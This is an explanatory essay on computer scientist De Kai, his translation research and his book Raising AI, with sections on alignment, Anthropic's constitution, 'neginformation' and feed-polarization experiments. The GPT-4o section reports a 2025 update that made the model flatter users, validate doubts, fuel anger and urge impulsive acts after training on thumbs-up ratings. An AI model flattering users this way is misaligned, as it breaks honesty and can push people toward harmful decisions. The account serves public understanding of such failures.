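# De Kai's "Raising AI" and the case for parenting machines toward good values

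## De Kai's translation and music systems

De Kai is a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) and at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, California. His surname is Wu, and he signs his research papers Dekai Wu. He worked on machine translation for about three decades, mostly between Chinese and English. He was also a member of an AI ethics council that Google announced in 2019. His book *Raising AI*, which MIT Press published in June 2025, argues that people should bring up AI systems roughly as they bring up children. Much of the interest in his views comes from the fact that he helped develop the kind of technology he criticises.

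That technology is machine learning, which means building a program by fitting it to examples, called training data, instead of writing its rules by hand. A translation program learns from sentences that human translators have already put into another language. A recommender system, which chooses and orders what a person sees in a feed, search result or video queue, usually predicts what that person will respond to, and it learns from records of what people clicked and watched. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns from vast amounts of text to predict and produce more text. In all these cases people supply the examples, mostly without intending to teach a machine.

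De Kai's HKUST page lists a computer engineering degree from the University of California at San Diego in 1984, a doctorate from Berkeley, a postdoctoral fellowship in Toronto and a post at HKUST from 1992. At Berkeley he joined a group that was hand-coding rules for understanding language, at a time when most AI researchers still wrote rules by hand. He later recalled on the Secure Talk Podcast that he decided within a week that the approach would never scale, and his thesis argued for machine learning instead. In December 2011 the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main scholarly society, named him one of its 17 Founding Fellows for "significant contributions to machine translation and the development of inversion transduction grammar".

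### Inversion transduction grammar

The grammar in that citation deals with word order. A program can learn from translated text how an English phrase is usually rendered in Chinese, but it still has to work out where each phrase goes. Ten phrases can be arranged in 3,628,800 different orders, so checking each order separately would take too long for a long sentence. The program can't simply keep the original order either, because that fails even on ordinary sentences.

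Wu (1997), in *Stochastic Inversion Transduction Grammars and Bilingual Parsing of Parallel Corpora*, proposed something in between. A rule in an ordinary grammar builds one phrase out of smaller ones. A rule in an inversion transduction grammar (ITG) builds a phrase and its translation at the same time, and it has only two ways to arrange the parts:

- The straight rule, A → [B C], puts B before C in both languages.
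- The inverted rule, A → ⟨B C⟩, puts B before C in the first language and C before B in the second.

Word rules at the bottom of the structure pair an English word with a Chinese word, or with nothing if the other language has no counterpart.

One of Wu's examples is the sentence "The Authority will be accountable to the Financial Secretary." Translated word for word, the Chinese version is "Authority will to Financial Secretary accountable." Straight rules, which keep the same order in both languages, join "Financial" to "Secretary" and then put "to" in front. A single inverted rule accounts for the whole difference in order by joining "be accountable" to "to the Financial Secretary", with the adjective first in English and last in Chinese. A grammar with only straight rules could not do this. Straight rules then add "will" and "the Authority" at the front. The words "the" and "be" have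 no counterparts in the Chinese.

Parsing works the other way round. The program starts with both finished sentences and searches for the tree of rules that could have produced the pair. Every rule carries a probability, and the program wants the tree with the highest product. It works upward from single words, and for each stretch of English (from position s to t) matched with each stretch of Chinese (u to v) it stores only the best analysis. To fill an entry it tries every point S at which the English could split and every point U at which the Chinese could split, and compares two products:

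- straight: P(A → [B C]) × best B(s–S, u–U) × best C(S–t, U–v)
- inverted: P(A → ⟨B C⟩) × best B(s–S, U–v) × best C(S–t, u–U)

The algorithm stores the larger product in the table and reuses it when working on larger stretches. For sentences of T and V words and a grammar with N phrase types, the number of steps grows as N³T³V³. With two 30-word sentences and one phrase type, that is at most on the order of 30⁶, or 729 million steps. By comparison, 30 items can be arranged in about 2.7 × 10³² orders.

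The saving depends on what the grammar leaves out. Number four English phrases 1, 2, 3, 4 and there are 24 orders in which their translations could appear. An ITG can produce 22 of them. The missing two are 2-4-1-3 and 3-1-4-2, and it is easy to see why: a rule can only join phrases that are neighbours in both languages. In 2-4-1-3 the neighbouring pairs are 2 and 4, 4 and 1, and 1 and 3, and none of these are neighbours in the original, so the parser has nowhere to start. (In 1-2-4-3, the pattern of the Financial Secretary sentence, it can start with 4 and 3.) The gap widens quickly as phrases are added:

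| Phrases | Orders an ITG can produce | All orders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 4 | 22 | 24 | 92% |
| 8 | 8,558 | 40,320 | 21% |
| 12 | 5,293,446 | 479,001,600 | 1.1% |
| 16 | 3,937,603,038 | 20,922,789,888,000 | 0.02% |

The restriction rules out nearly all possible orders, which would be a problem if real translations needed them. Wu looked for the two forbidden patterns among the arguments of verbs in his English and Chinese data and found no real examples. He expected this to hold for languages with fairly fixed word order and few inflections, but not for languages that let words move freely. The restriction therefore rests partly on an empirical assumption about language, which he checked on a favourable pair.

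The 1997 results were useful but modest. Wu gave the program a single phrase type, the two rules and a dictionary that earlier programs had learned from parallel Hong Kong texts, but no real grammar. It had to work out from about 2,000 sentence pairs which words group together. When he checked a random sample against groupings done by hand, 80% of the program's English groupings and 78% of its Chinese ones were right. He blamed most of the errors on the dictionary. He wrote that ITGs remained "inadequate as full-fledged translation models". They were best at analysing existing translations, which is how a statistical system gets its raw material.

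Later work brought the grammar closer to translating by itself. In *Unsupervised learning of bilingual categories in inversion transduction grammar induction*, Saers and Wu (2013) described a program that learned its own phrase types from unlabelled Chinese-English text. Its score on BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with human reference translations, rose from 17.53 to 20.93. De Kai's group was also unhappy with BLEU and built a rival measure, MEANT, which compares the semantic frames of two sentences, roughly who did what to whom. Boitet, Blanchon and colleagues (2009) also criticised BLEU in *Evolution of MT with the Web*, complaining that researchers kept using it to measure quality although many knew that it tracked human judgement badly.

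### The claim about Google Translate

De Kai's publicity makes a much bigger claim than the society's citation. The Bookseller's *Raising AI* describes him as best known for building "the world's first global-scale online language translator", which "spawned" Google Translate, Yahoo Translate and Microsoft Bing. Luma's *De Kai*, his own profile on an events site, has almost the same sentence. Of the two claims in it, that he was first and that the other systems descend from his, one has much stronger evidence than the other.

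The claim that De Kai's translation system was first is at least plausible if narrowed from "first global-scale" to "first from English to Chinese". Wang's *Linguist Teaches Machines the Mysteries of Language*, a South China Morning Post profile from early 2012, reports that De Kai launched a multilingual engine, Silc, in 1995 and that it handled the first web translations from English to Chinese. Lebert's *The Web, a Multilingual Encyclopedia* (2012) dates Babel Fish, the free translator that many early web users remember, to 1997. If Wang's date is right, Silc launched two years earlier, but the profile draws heavily on De Kai himself.

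Wang also describes the research behind it, in which De Kai's programs learned from the bilingual transcripts of Hong Kong's Legislative Council by counting how often an English phrase and a Chinese phrase appeared in matching passages. Wang credits the programs with accuracy of "86 to 96 per cent". This is probably not the share of sentences translated correctly, because in the 1997 paper 86% is the accuracy of the entries in the learned dictionary. Wang does not say whether Silc used ITG, but De Kai's own assessment of ITGs as translation models, two years after the launch, suggests that Silc is very unlikely to have relied on ITG alone.

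De Kai chaired iSilk, a company with a working translation product. Dürst used its site as the example of web translation between English and Chinese in *The WWW Helps Machine Translation*, a 1999 slide on the World Wide Web Consortium's website. According to the South China Morning Post's *Translation software developer opts for business of licensing of technology*, iSilk offered free online translation, then closed its public portal within nine months and licensed the software to other sites, starting with Hongkong.com.

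Accounts of Google's translation service trace it to earlier work by the engineer Franz Och, not to the De Kai system said to have "spawned" it. Google began offering translation in 2001 with a commercial system, and Och's *Breaking down the language barrier* (2012), published by Google, explains what replaced it. Google recruited Och while he was working on data-driven translation in projects for DARPA, the US military's research agency. His team's first competitive system needed 40 hours and 1,000 machines to translate 1,000 sentences. A year later it took under a second per sentence, and in early 2006 Google released it for Chinese and then Arabic. Xconomy's *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011) adds that the team started from systems Och already had, and that by October 2007 it had replaced the hand-written rules Google had been licensing from the firm Systran. In *Statistical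 machine translation live*, Och (2006) announced the new service and described feeding a computer billions of words, including matched translations, and applying statistical learning to them. Neither of Och's posts mentions De Kai, HKUST or ITG.

The claim is no better supported for Yahoo and Microsoft. According to Xconomy, Yahoo hosted Babel Fish, which ran on Systran's technology, so it used the hand-written method that De Kai had rejected as a student. According to Boitet and colleagues, Microsoft's researchers were building their own system from about 1998, with hand-written analysis and a middle stage that learned from matched English and Spanish sentences.

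Google's system changed again in November 2016, when it moved from statistical to neural translation, according to Wikipedia's *Google Translate*. A neural network learns to map whole sentences through layers of adjustable numbers and doesn't need an explicit table of phrases or grammar rules. De Kai's group tried to combine neural networks with his grammar. In 2019, Yan, Wu and Kumyol published a neural network that kept ITG-style trees. They presented it as a departure from the usual neural translation models, which suggests how far the mainstream had moved away from his grammar.

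De Kai can still claim a considerable amount. He was working on statistical translation between Chinese and English in the early 1990s, years before the United States funded work on Chinese, and he chose to learn from data when, as late as 2009, most working translation systems were still hand-crafted. He did not invent the general approach; his 1997 paper cites statistical work on translated text by Peter Brown and colleagues from 1990. A later biography, Videotage's *De Kai 吳德愷*, refers to "laying the groundwork for tools like Google Translate". That is defensible if "groundwork" means research that a whole field could draw on, but "spawned" implies direct descent from his work, and Google's own history points to a different origin.

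### Rap replies as translation

De Kai has long used "translation" to mean more than converting one language into another. In 2012 he told Wang that thinking is translating the world into an internal language, and that children learn to speak by matching what they hear to what they see. He said that making a computer learn English from English sentences alone was like blindfolding a child and tying it to a chair. Large language models have since become fluent by learning almost entirely from text. His book later built on the comparison between machines and children.

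His group tested the wider idea on hip-hop. In a rap battle, one performer delivers a line and the other answers it. In *Modeling Hip Hop Challenge-Response Lyrics as Machine Translation*, Wu, Addanki and Saers (2013) treated the challenge as the sentence to translate and the answer as its translation. The program trained on pairs of lyric lines instead of paired English and Chinese, and it learned which phrases tend to answer which without being given a definition of rhyme. A separate program learned to detect rhymes without labelled examples, and the replies got better when the group used it to improve the training data.

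Judging the replies was harder than producing them, because a line of rap has no correct reply to compare with. In *Evaluating Improvised Hip Hop Lyrics*, Addanki and Wu (2014) asked human evaluators to rate replies in English and French for fluency and rhyming, and compared their system, FREESTYLE, with several others. They also measured how much the evaluators agreed, whether agreement varied with the length of the challenge, and how much it depended on precise definitions. They found the task highly subjective and offered the two criteria only as a first step. The experiment shows that the translation machinery works for more than translating between languages, but it is weak evidence for a theory of thinking.

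De Kai is also a percussionist and makes electronic music that combines musical traditions, including a track that turns the shifting metres of flamenco into breakbeats. In 2015 the International Computer Music Association gave a presentation award to his research on how a machine can learn the relationships between musical languages.

### The "Oppenheimer moment"

He dates a change of heart to about the same year. On the Secure Talk Podcast, he said he had chosen to work on Chinese and English because, in the Hong Kong of the early 1990s, still under British rule, a small English-speaking class and a large Chinese-speaking public could barely understand each other. He thought translation might prevent the misunderstandings that lead to conflict. About ten years before the interview, he realised that similar techniques in social media feeds, search and recommendation engines were dividing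 people into groups that no longer heard one another. He calls this his "Oppenheimer moment", after the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs.

The comparison to Oppenheimer is loose, both as praise and as an accusation. Oppenheimer ran the project that made the bomb, whereas De Kai does not say that he built any of the feeds he objects to. His translation systems also learn from human behaviour, but their goal is different. Engineers fit a translation program to what human translators wrote, while they usually fit a recommender system to what will get a response. De Kai makes a similar distinction. Asked whether he had ever built something he regretted, he answered that he "sort of" had, but that the trouble lay in how others deployed the techniques. He said he could not remember anyone telling him, in more than thirty years, that using AI for translation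 was dangerous.

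## The argument of "Raising AI" and the dispute over who the parents are

De Kai wrote *Raising AI* mainly for readers who will never train a model, and he asks them to see themselves as parents. Across the book's preface, his talks and his interviews, the argument has five steps:

1. AI systems are neither gods nor slaves. On the Secure Talk Podcast, De Kai said that people who picture hostile machine gods, as Hollywood does, overlook the damage AI is already doing. People who call AI "just a tool" forget that carburettors don't influence what a population thinks. He considers children a better comparison.
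2. Like children, AI systems learn by imitation. They pick up patterns from what people write, click and watch, and pass those patterns on to everyone else.
3. "We are the training data", as De Kai writes in the preface, which the bookseller Porchlight published as *An Excerpt from Raising AI*.
4. Everyone who goes online is therefore a role model, with a parent's responsibility for how the systems turn out.
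5. Time is short. In an October 2025 talk, which Georgetown University's *AI Pioneer De Kai Urges Humans to ‘Parent’ Artificial Intelligence Responsibly* reports, he called his listeners "the last generation of humans that gets to parent AIs". AI systems in the laboratories, he said, will do most of the raising after that.

The second step treats two kinds of learning as one. A language model imitates people's writing fairly literally, but a recommender system only learns what gets a response. Someone who never writes an insult but always stops to read one still trains the feed to show insults. For feeds, then, the example people set matters less than what they give their attention to.

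De Kai advises readers to click more on stories from contrasting perspectives and about other cultures, and to like or share reasoned, respectful discussions instead of trolling. He also wants something like parent-teacher associations for AI and for the public to hold technology companies accountable for how they train their systems, according to Gaston (2025) in *AI Pioneer De Kai Urges ‘Parenting’ Approach to Guide Artificial Intelligence Ethically*.

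### What the 800 billion counts

The book's publicity describes a world of 8 billion humans and "perhaps 800 billion AIs", or 100 AIs per person. On the podcast, the host multiplied 8 billion devices by about 100 AI systems each, while De Kai multiplied 8 billion people by at least 100 AIs each, such as those of YouTube, Reddit, Netflix, Apple and Google.

So the figure counts pairings of a person with a service. It counts YouTube's recommender once for every person on Earth, including infants and people who have never been online. If everyone used the same hundred services, and each ran one trained system, there would be only a hundred systems.

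The way De Kai counts AIs affects the argument as well as the publicity. By his count, each person has about a hundred artificial children at home. If he counted trained systems instead, billions of people would share the same few. His count has some merit because services keep a separate history for each user and adjust what that user sees, but each person's share in the underlying common system is tiny.

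De Kai also estimates that a child has heard about 15 million words by the age of four, and that a modern language model needs roughly the square of that, or 225 trillion. He treats this as an order of magnitude and uses it to argue that current models mostly memorise. But it also counts against his fourth step, because it suggests that one person has very little influence on a model. Someone who posts a million words in a lifetime would supply one part in 225 million of the training data, or about one in 22 million if the estimate is ten times too high. Parents have far more influence on a child than that. The responsibility looks more like the kind people have for the climate, where individual restraint adds up only if very many people join in, and where most campaigners also want power stations regulated.

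### "Alignment to what?"

Parents also have to know what they want to teach, and De Kai thinks AI researchers have neglected that question. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Many people saw the crisis as a fight over whether to build AI faster or slow down for safety. De Kai called that choice a red herring in a New York Times piece, which The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted that December as *Should A.I. accelerate?* He wanted to do both, speeding up work on systems that calm hostility and slowing the deployment of algorithms that line up one conspiracy theory after another. The systems he wanted to speed up included a project of his own that checks facts and rephrases them to reduce readers' implicit biases.

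In the same piece, he questions alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals and values that people intend, by asking what kind of human objectives they should be aligned to. Researchers usually train a system to maximise an objective function, a numerical score of how well it is doing. That can work for a narrow task, and he cites a medical system that detected 99% of abnormal chest X-rays. He doubts that anyone can write such a score for humanity's goals, because people disagree about how to weigh free speech against safety from harmful speech, or instant gratification against long-term happiness. He asks how everyone could agree if a handful of OpenAI's leaders could not.

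The general point is stronger than the example. The board publicly complained that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, and people who share every goal for AI can still quarrel over candour. De Kai's question also leaves out half of the problem, because engineers who agreed on all their values would still have to get a system to act on them. That was the task of the OpenAI "superalignment" programme he mentions.

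He doesn't think they can do it with fixed rules. De Kai, in *Chasing the Mirage of “Ethical” AI*, an article adapted from the book, calls a rule-based AI constitution "a pipe dream" and gives three reasons:

- Rules conflict. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. An AI driving a trolley towards five people breaks the law if it stays on course, and also if it turns and hits one bystander.
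- Most of the danger he sees comes from what AI systems communicate, and it is hard to judge whether showing or withholding a piece of information will harm someone.
- Machine-learning systems absorb the culture around them, so engineers can't hardwire an ethical law into them any more than parents can hardwire one into a child.

According to Gaston, De Kai would instead teach "metavalues", principles about how to hold and weigh values. His example is the Golden Rule, which he considers common to many cultures. The rule does settle some disputes. Suppose a chatbot summarises the gun control debate for a woman who favours stricter laws. She would object if it gave a gun owner only the weakest arguments for her side. By the Golden Rule, she must accept a full and fair account of his arguments, and he must accept one of hers. This settles their dispute about the summary, though they still disagree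 about guns.

The Golden Rule helps much less when people want different treatment. Suppose a man posts a joke mocking a religion, and a believer asks the platform to remove it. He would let anyone mock his own convictions, so he thinks the joke should stay. She would never mock another person's faith and expects the same restraint from him. Both sincerely apply the rule and reach opposite conclusions. De Kai lists free speech versus safety from harmful speech as one of the trade-offs, but his metavalue does not resolve it.

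Some of the other values De Kai wants AI systems to learn are openly disputed, including diversity, inclusion, open-mindedness and Enlightenment principles. Gaston notes that the Trump administration opposed diversity and inclusion programmes and that China prioritises political censorship in AI training. De Kai's narrower goal, that AI should be able to engage with diverse viewpoints, is easier to defend, and the Golden Rule serves it reasonably well.

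### Reviewers and the "wrong parents" objection

Most reviewers liked the book. Kirkus Reviews found it clear and engaging and its suggestions thoughtful, and noted in passing that it does not dwell on the economics of AI companies. Caitlin Cacciatore, writing for Foreword Reviews, found hope in the idea that everyone online is a parent, given how many large companies have neglected their parental duties. The reviewer in Mindplex's *We are the training data* (2025) resolved to stop impulsively liking posts, even accurate ones, that could do harm if amplified. In *Science*, Adrian Woolfson asked how anyone could produce well-brought-up systems in practice. According to his review, as quoted in Simanaitis Says' *Giving A.I. Wisdom and Maturity* (2025), part of De Kai's answer is to replace data-hungry "Goliath" systems with "David" systems that learn from much smaller, selected datasets, a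 change ordinary users can't make.

The harshest review appeared in 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety write. Its author, whom a commenter addresses as Ramya, likes the comparison with children but thinks De Kai has chosen the wrong parents. Ramya's *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations* points out that children also copy siblings, classmates and neighbours, who don't become parents as a result. A parent takes responsibility for a child, controls its early surroundings and shapes its values before it goes out into the world. Users can't do any of this because they have no access to the training process.

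Ramya would give the role of parent to the engineers who train a model and later to the companies that deploy it, and sees users as the community that the child moves through. Clicking on more varied stories may improve a person's own feed, but Ramya calls this harm reduction because it has little or no effect on how the algorithm behaves at scale. The book gives a web address for readers who want to form parent-teacher associations. Ten months after publication, Ramya found that the address led to a subscription page for De Kai's newsletter, which did not mention such associations.

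De Kai's best reply comes from his Georgetown talk. He said people would remain the role models whatever he did with regulators, or with colleagues at technology companies on guardrails. He added that anyone who works in machine learning knows how few things "we" really control, and said, "We control the training data." He has a point, since engineers can't write a model's behaviour line by line and most of their examples have to come from people. But "we" covers two groups here: the public, which produces most of the data, and the companies, which decide what to collect, what to throw out and how much each part should count.

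Ramya is less fair in comparing De Kai to an absentee parent who blames the environment. De Kai made demands of companies, researchers and regulators in his New York Times piece, and on the podcast he complained that universities train legions of engineers who don't think about the ethical consequences of what they build. Even his proposal for parent-teacher associations implies that someone other than the parents runs the school. His mistake is to call everyone a parent when their powers are so unequal.

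Other researchers apply the parenting metaphor to developers. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue that developers align a model with human values only after it has acquired its main abilities, which leaves the values shallow and the model easily misaligned. They want developers to build alignment into training from the start.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

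An episode at OpenAI shows what users and a laboratory each contribute. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more flattering. OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

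De Kai describes AI systems as attention-seeking children who want approval, and in this case the description is close to how the training works. After a chatbot has learned to predict text, developers adjust it using scores for its answers, called reward signals, to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that its changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI said the ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

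Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while 50% of users approve of the honest answer and 90% approve of the flattering one:

| Answer | Main signal | User approval | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

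The flattering answer wins once the ratings count for more than a third of the total. At 50%, the company could reverse the result by changing one number, while users could reverse it only if more than one in five of them changed their vote, bringing approval of the flattering answer below 70%.

OpenAI also knew, as its users did not, that some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. It released the update anyway because users in a small trial seemed to like it, a decision it later called wrong. So De Kai is right that ordinary people's behaviour can shape a model and that instant gratification is a worry. But the users shaped this model by rewarding answers, not by setting an example, and most of them probably thought they were only rating a reply. OpenAI chose to train on the ratings, decided how to combine them with its other signals, and released the result.

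### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic, another AI company, has gone further and written down the values it wants its Claude models to have. Its 2023 constitution was a list of principles, some based on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The much longer version published in January 2026 is mostly explanation. *Constitutional AI Alignment*, a forum post about the document, praises this approach because a model that understands the reasons for a decision should behave better in situations its developers did not foresee. Anthropic says it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, but it keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping people make weapons capable of mass casualties. It also tells Claude not to flatter users.

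De Kai called hardwired constitutions a pipe dream, but Anthropic uses its constitution in training instead of hardwiring it. Claude also uses the document to write practice conversations and rank possible answers. This supports De Kai's view that machines have to learn values from examples, and gives some support to his forecast that AI systems will raise later AI systems. It does not support the idea that the public are the parents. The forum post argues that a language model that has learned its behaviour from ours is not aligned by default. On that view, a laboratory has to correct what the model learns from people's writing, and the laboratory decides what counts as a correction.

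In 2023 Anthropic tried opening that process to the public. It worked with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project to have about 1,000 Americans draft a constitution, then trained an experimental model on it. Anthropic later added one principle from that research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. This comes closer to a parent-teacher association for AI than anything an individual can do by clicking, though the company still decided whom to ask and what to keep.

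Chirag Shah, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, published a different book called *Raising AI* in 2026, which starts from a parent's authority rather than, as De Kai does, from a parent's example. In an essay for Rorotoko, a website where scholars present their own books, Shah proposes granting AI autonomy in three stages. Under "Conformity", people impose strict rules while a system's abilities are narrow; under "Consultation", they explain and negotiate as those abilities broaden; and under "Collaboration", they treat it as a partner once it has surpassed them in some fields. He does not claim that AI is a child or conscious, and says he is borrowing only the method. His plan leaves less room for dispute about who the parents are, because only people who can withhold autonomy can grant it, and a person scrolling through a feed can't. But Shah still runs into De Kai's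 question, because he writes that doing the job well requires people to say explicitly what they actually value, which he considers the harder half.

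## Neginformation and the charge that feeds divide people

De Kai believes that AI systems mislead people less by spreading lies than by spreading true material with something important left out. He calls such material "neginformation" and presents it as the missing piece of a classification that many public bodies use. Claire Wardle, who studies misleading content, and the writer Hossein Derakhshan drew up that classification for the Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* report. It has three types, which De Kai quotes in *Raising AI, Chapter 12* (2025):

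- Misinformation is false information that someone shares without meaning harm.
- Disinformation is false information that someone knowingly shares to cause harm.
- Malinformation is genuine information that someone shares to cause harm, often by making private material public.

De Kai objects that truth and intent are independent of each other, so there ought to be four combinations. In a talk at TEDxKlagenfurt, De Kai (2025), in *How Partial Truths Are A Threat To Democracy*, arranged them in a grid:

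| | Spread through malice | Spread through negligence |
|---|---|---|
| **Outright falsehood** | Disinformation | Misinformation |
| **Partial truth that omits crucial context** | Malinformation | Neginformation |

De Kai's example is a video in which a dozen people beat and kick two others. Most viewers sympathize with the two. But the clip leaves out the preceding 20 seconds, in which the two fired guns at an unarmed crowd that was trying to hide. Anyone who shares the clip in good faith, without checking what came before, is spreading neginformation.

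A fact-checker will find that the footage is real, and a security team looking for propagandists will find only "Uncle Mike", De Kai's name for the ordinary relative who keeps resharing misleading posts but means no harm. A feed could therefore demote every known falsehood and every known bad actor and still show the clip to millions of people.

De Kai then asks his audience to imagine sympathising first with the two people on the ground and then with the crowd. He expects them to look harder for excuses for whichever side they like and to blame the other side's violence on bad character, a habit psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. Such biases have more influence when context is left out. A recommender system can reinforce them without understanding them. If people who dislike one group respond more to clips that make it look bad, a system fitted to their responses will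 show them more of those clips. De Kai adds that first impressions are hard to undo. He says people revise their beliefs too little when they see new evidence and may even hold them more strongly, which is known as the backfire effect.

Later experiments have mostly failed to reproduce the backfire effect, which Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2010. They tested a correction which said that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion. Conservatives who read it became more likely to believe that Iraq did have them and that Saddam Hussein had hidden or destroyed them before US forces arrived. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that caused the effect. These results suggest that showing people the missing 20 seconds would usually help, which should be welcome news for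 De Kai.

### Whether the gap was there

Wardle and Derakhshan drew their classification as two overlapping circles, one for falseness and one for intent to harm. The circles form three regions, which is a simpler explanation for the three types than De Kai's, that people find things in threes unusually credible. Genuine information shared without intent to harm, such as bus timetables and most ordinary conversation, falls outside both circles and doesn't need a name as a kind of information disorder.

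De Kai gets a fourth kind by changing one of the categories from "genuine" to "partial truth". He also has to redefine malinformation. In the talk he defined it as truths or partial truths that people share to cause harm, "often by selectively omitting crucial context". The definition in his book chapter does not include omission. Under that definition, a man who publishes an ex-partner's intimate photographs is spreading malinformation even if no context is missing, but his act does not fit anywhere in the grid. De Kai's version has some basis in the original diagram, which also classes deliberate changes to the context, date or time of genuine content as malinformation.

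De Kai told the audience that before his book and recent talks neginformation "didn't even have a name". The word is his, but other people had already described most of what it covers. Wardle's guide for First Draft, *Understanding Information disorder*, uses seven categories that the organisation first published in February 2017. One category, "misleading content", includes selective quotations and cropped photographs. Another, "false context", covers genuine material with a new and misleading frame. Psychologists use "paltering" for misleading someone with true statements, though a palterer does it on purpose. Simion's *Knowledge and Disinformation* (2023) defined disinformation as content that tends to generate ignorance, which requires neither falsehood nor intent.

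Wardle discusses a case that belongs in De Kai's fourth cell. In the summer of 2018, a photograph of a child in a cage received over 20,000 retweets. The photograph was real, but it came from a staged protest against immigration policy, and the man who posted it didn't know that. Wardle classed it as misinformation. So researchers had considered the problem De Kai suggests they ignored, but they had grouped careless half-truths with careless falsehoods. His separate category is useful mainly because the remedy for a half-truth is to supply the missing context rather than correct a false claim.

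Facebook gave its fact-checking partners a "missing context" label in 2020, so they could do more than rate posts true or false. But De Kai has a point about the limits of fact-checking, since First Draft reports that platforms' programmes sometimes treat genuine material that has been reframed as ineligible for checking.

One problem with the concept is deciding which context is crucial. If footage from a minute earlier showed members of the crowd setting fire to the gunmen's house, the longer clip that De Kai treats as the full story would be neginformation too. The same problem could recur with each earlier event in the quarrel. Wardle recalls struggling to define "misleading" when an engineer at a large technology company asked her to. She thought AI was a long way from detecting such content. Language models have since become much better at judging what a post implies, but they can't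 compare a clip with footage that nobody has uploaded.

The other problem is that the "neg" in the name implies negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, and Uncle Mike can hardly check for 20 seconds of video he has no reason to think exist. Whoever cut the clip is in a much better position to know about them, and sometimes the platform is too.

### Partial truths and lies

De Kai claims that partial truths are more misleading than outright lies and far more common. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) come close to testing both claims in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*. To estimate how far content on Facebook had put Americans off COVID-19 vaccines, they ran experiments with 18,725 people, measuring how reading about vaccines changed participants' intention to get vaccinated. They then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to extend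 the estimates to 13,206 vaccine-related links.

A link's total impact depended on how many people saw it and how strongly it affected each of them. Misinformation flagged by fact-checkers was more persuasive per view, according to MIT Sloan (2024), but unflagged misleading material reached far more people. Allen and colleagues concluded that unflagged content encouraging vaccine scepticism had 46 times the impact of flagged misinformation. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* gives the example of an accurate article about a young, healthy person who died after being vaccinated. Readers who don't know how rare such deaths were may draw the wrong conclusion.

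In a hypothetical case, false stories do ten times as much damage per view as accurate but misleading ones, but people view the misleading ones 460 times as often. The misleading stories then do 46 times as much damage in total.

The study therefore supports De Kai on volume and contradicts him on persuasiveness, at least for vaccines. Its comparison isn't exactly his, because fact-checkers miss some falsehoods, so an unflagged story may still be false. The estimates also concern people's intentions to get vaccinated, not whether they did. According to VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*, the best predictor of how much a story put people off vaccination was how strongly it implied that vaccines were a health risk. This finding helps De Kai's case, because an accurate story can imply as much risk as a false one.

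Later work has not settled the more general claim. Taer argued in 2026 that deception which preserves the truth can be more dangerous than outright lies, but the argument is theoretical.

### Experiments on polarization

De Kai blames feeds for more than individual misleading posts. In his Georgetown talk, he said AI systems decide what people don't see, which he called "algorithmic censorship". He argued that people fear groups they know little about, and that this fear turns into anger and hatred and eventually into dehumanization. The closest thing researchers routinely measure is affective polarization, or dislike of people on the other political side as distinct from disagreement about policy. They usually ask people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). To test whether feeds are responsible, they change the feeds of randomly chosen users and compare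 the ratings.

Academics working with Meta ran the best-known early experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. They gave some users a chronological feed, removed reshared posts for others, and showed a third group less from politically like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization. But in an earlier experiment, reported in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2020) invited Facebook users to follow news outlets from either their own political side or the other. Those invited to follow opposing outlets ended up slightly less hostile to the other party.

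In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to change how much hostile political content people saw on X. A language model marked political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved marked posts down the feed for one group and inserted extra ones for another. *Science* published the study in 2025.

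Two studies extended this work. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five new ranking methods on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. Some methods promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. Another method added news from reliable outlets across the political spectrum. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid people to use either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one.

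| Experiment | Participants and length | Change to the feed | Effect on feelings about the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2020 | About 23,000 in each experiment, three months | Chronological order, no reshares, or fewer like-minded sources | None detected |
| Levy | 17,635 in the final survey, two months | Offer of opposing instead of like-minded outlets | Gap between own and other party 0.58 degrees smaller |
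| Piccardi and colleagues | 727, one week | Hostile posts pushed down | Other party 2.11 degrees warmer |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 529, one week | Hostile posts added | Other party 2.48 degrees colder |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965, seven weeks | Algorithm switched on or off | None detected |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386, six months | Five new rankings, taken together | Gap between own and other party 1.5 degrees smaller |

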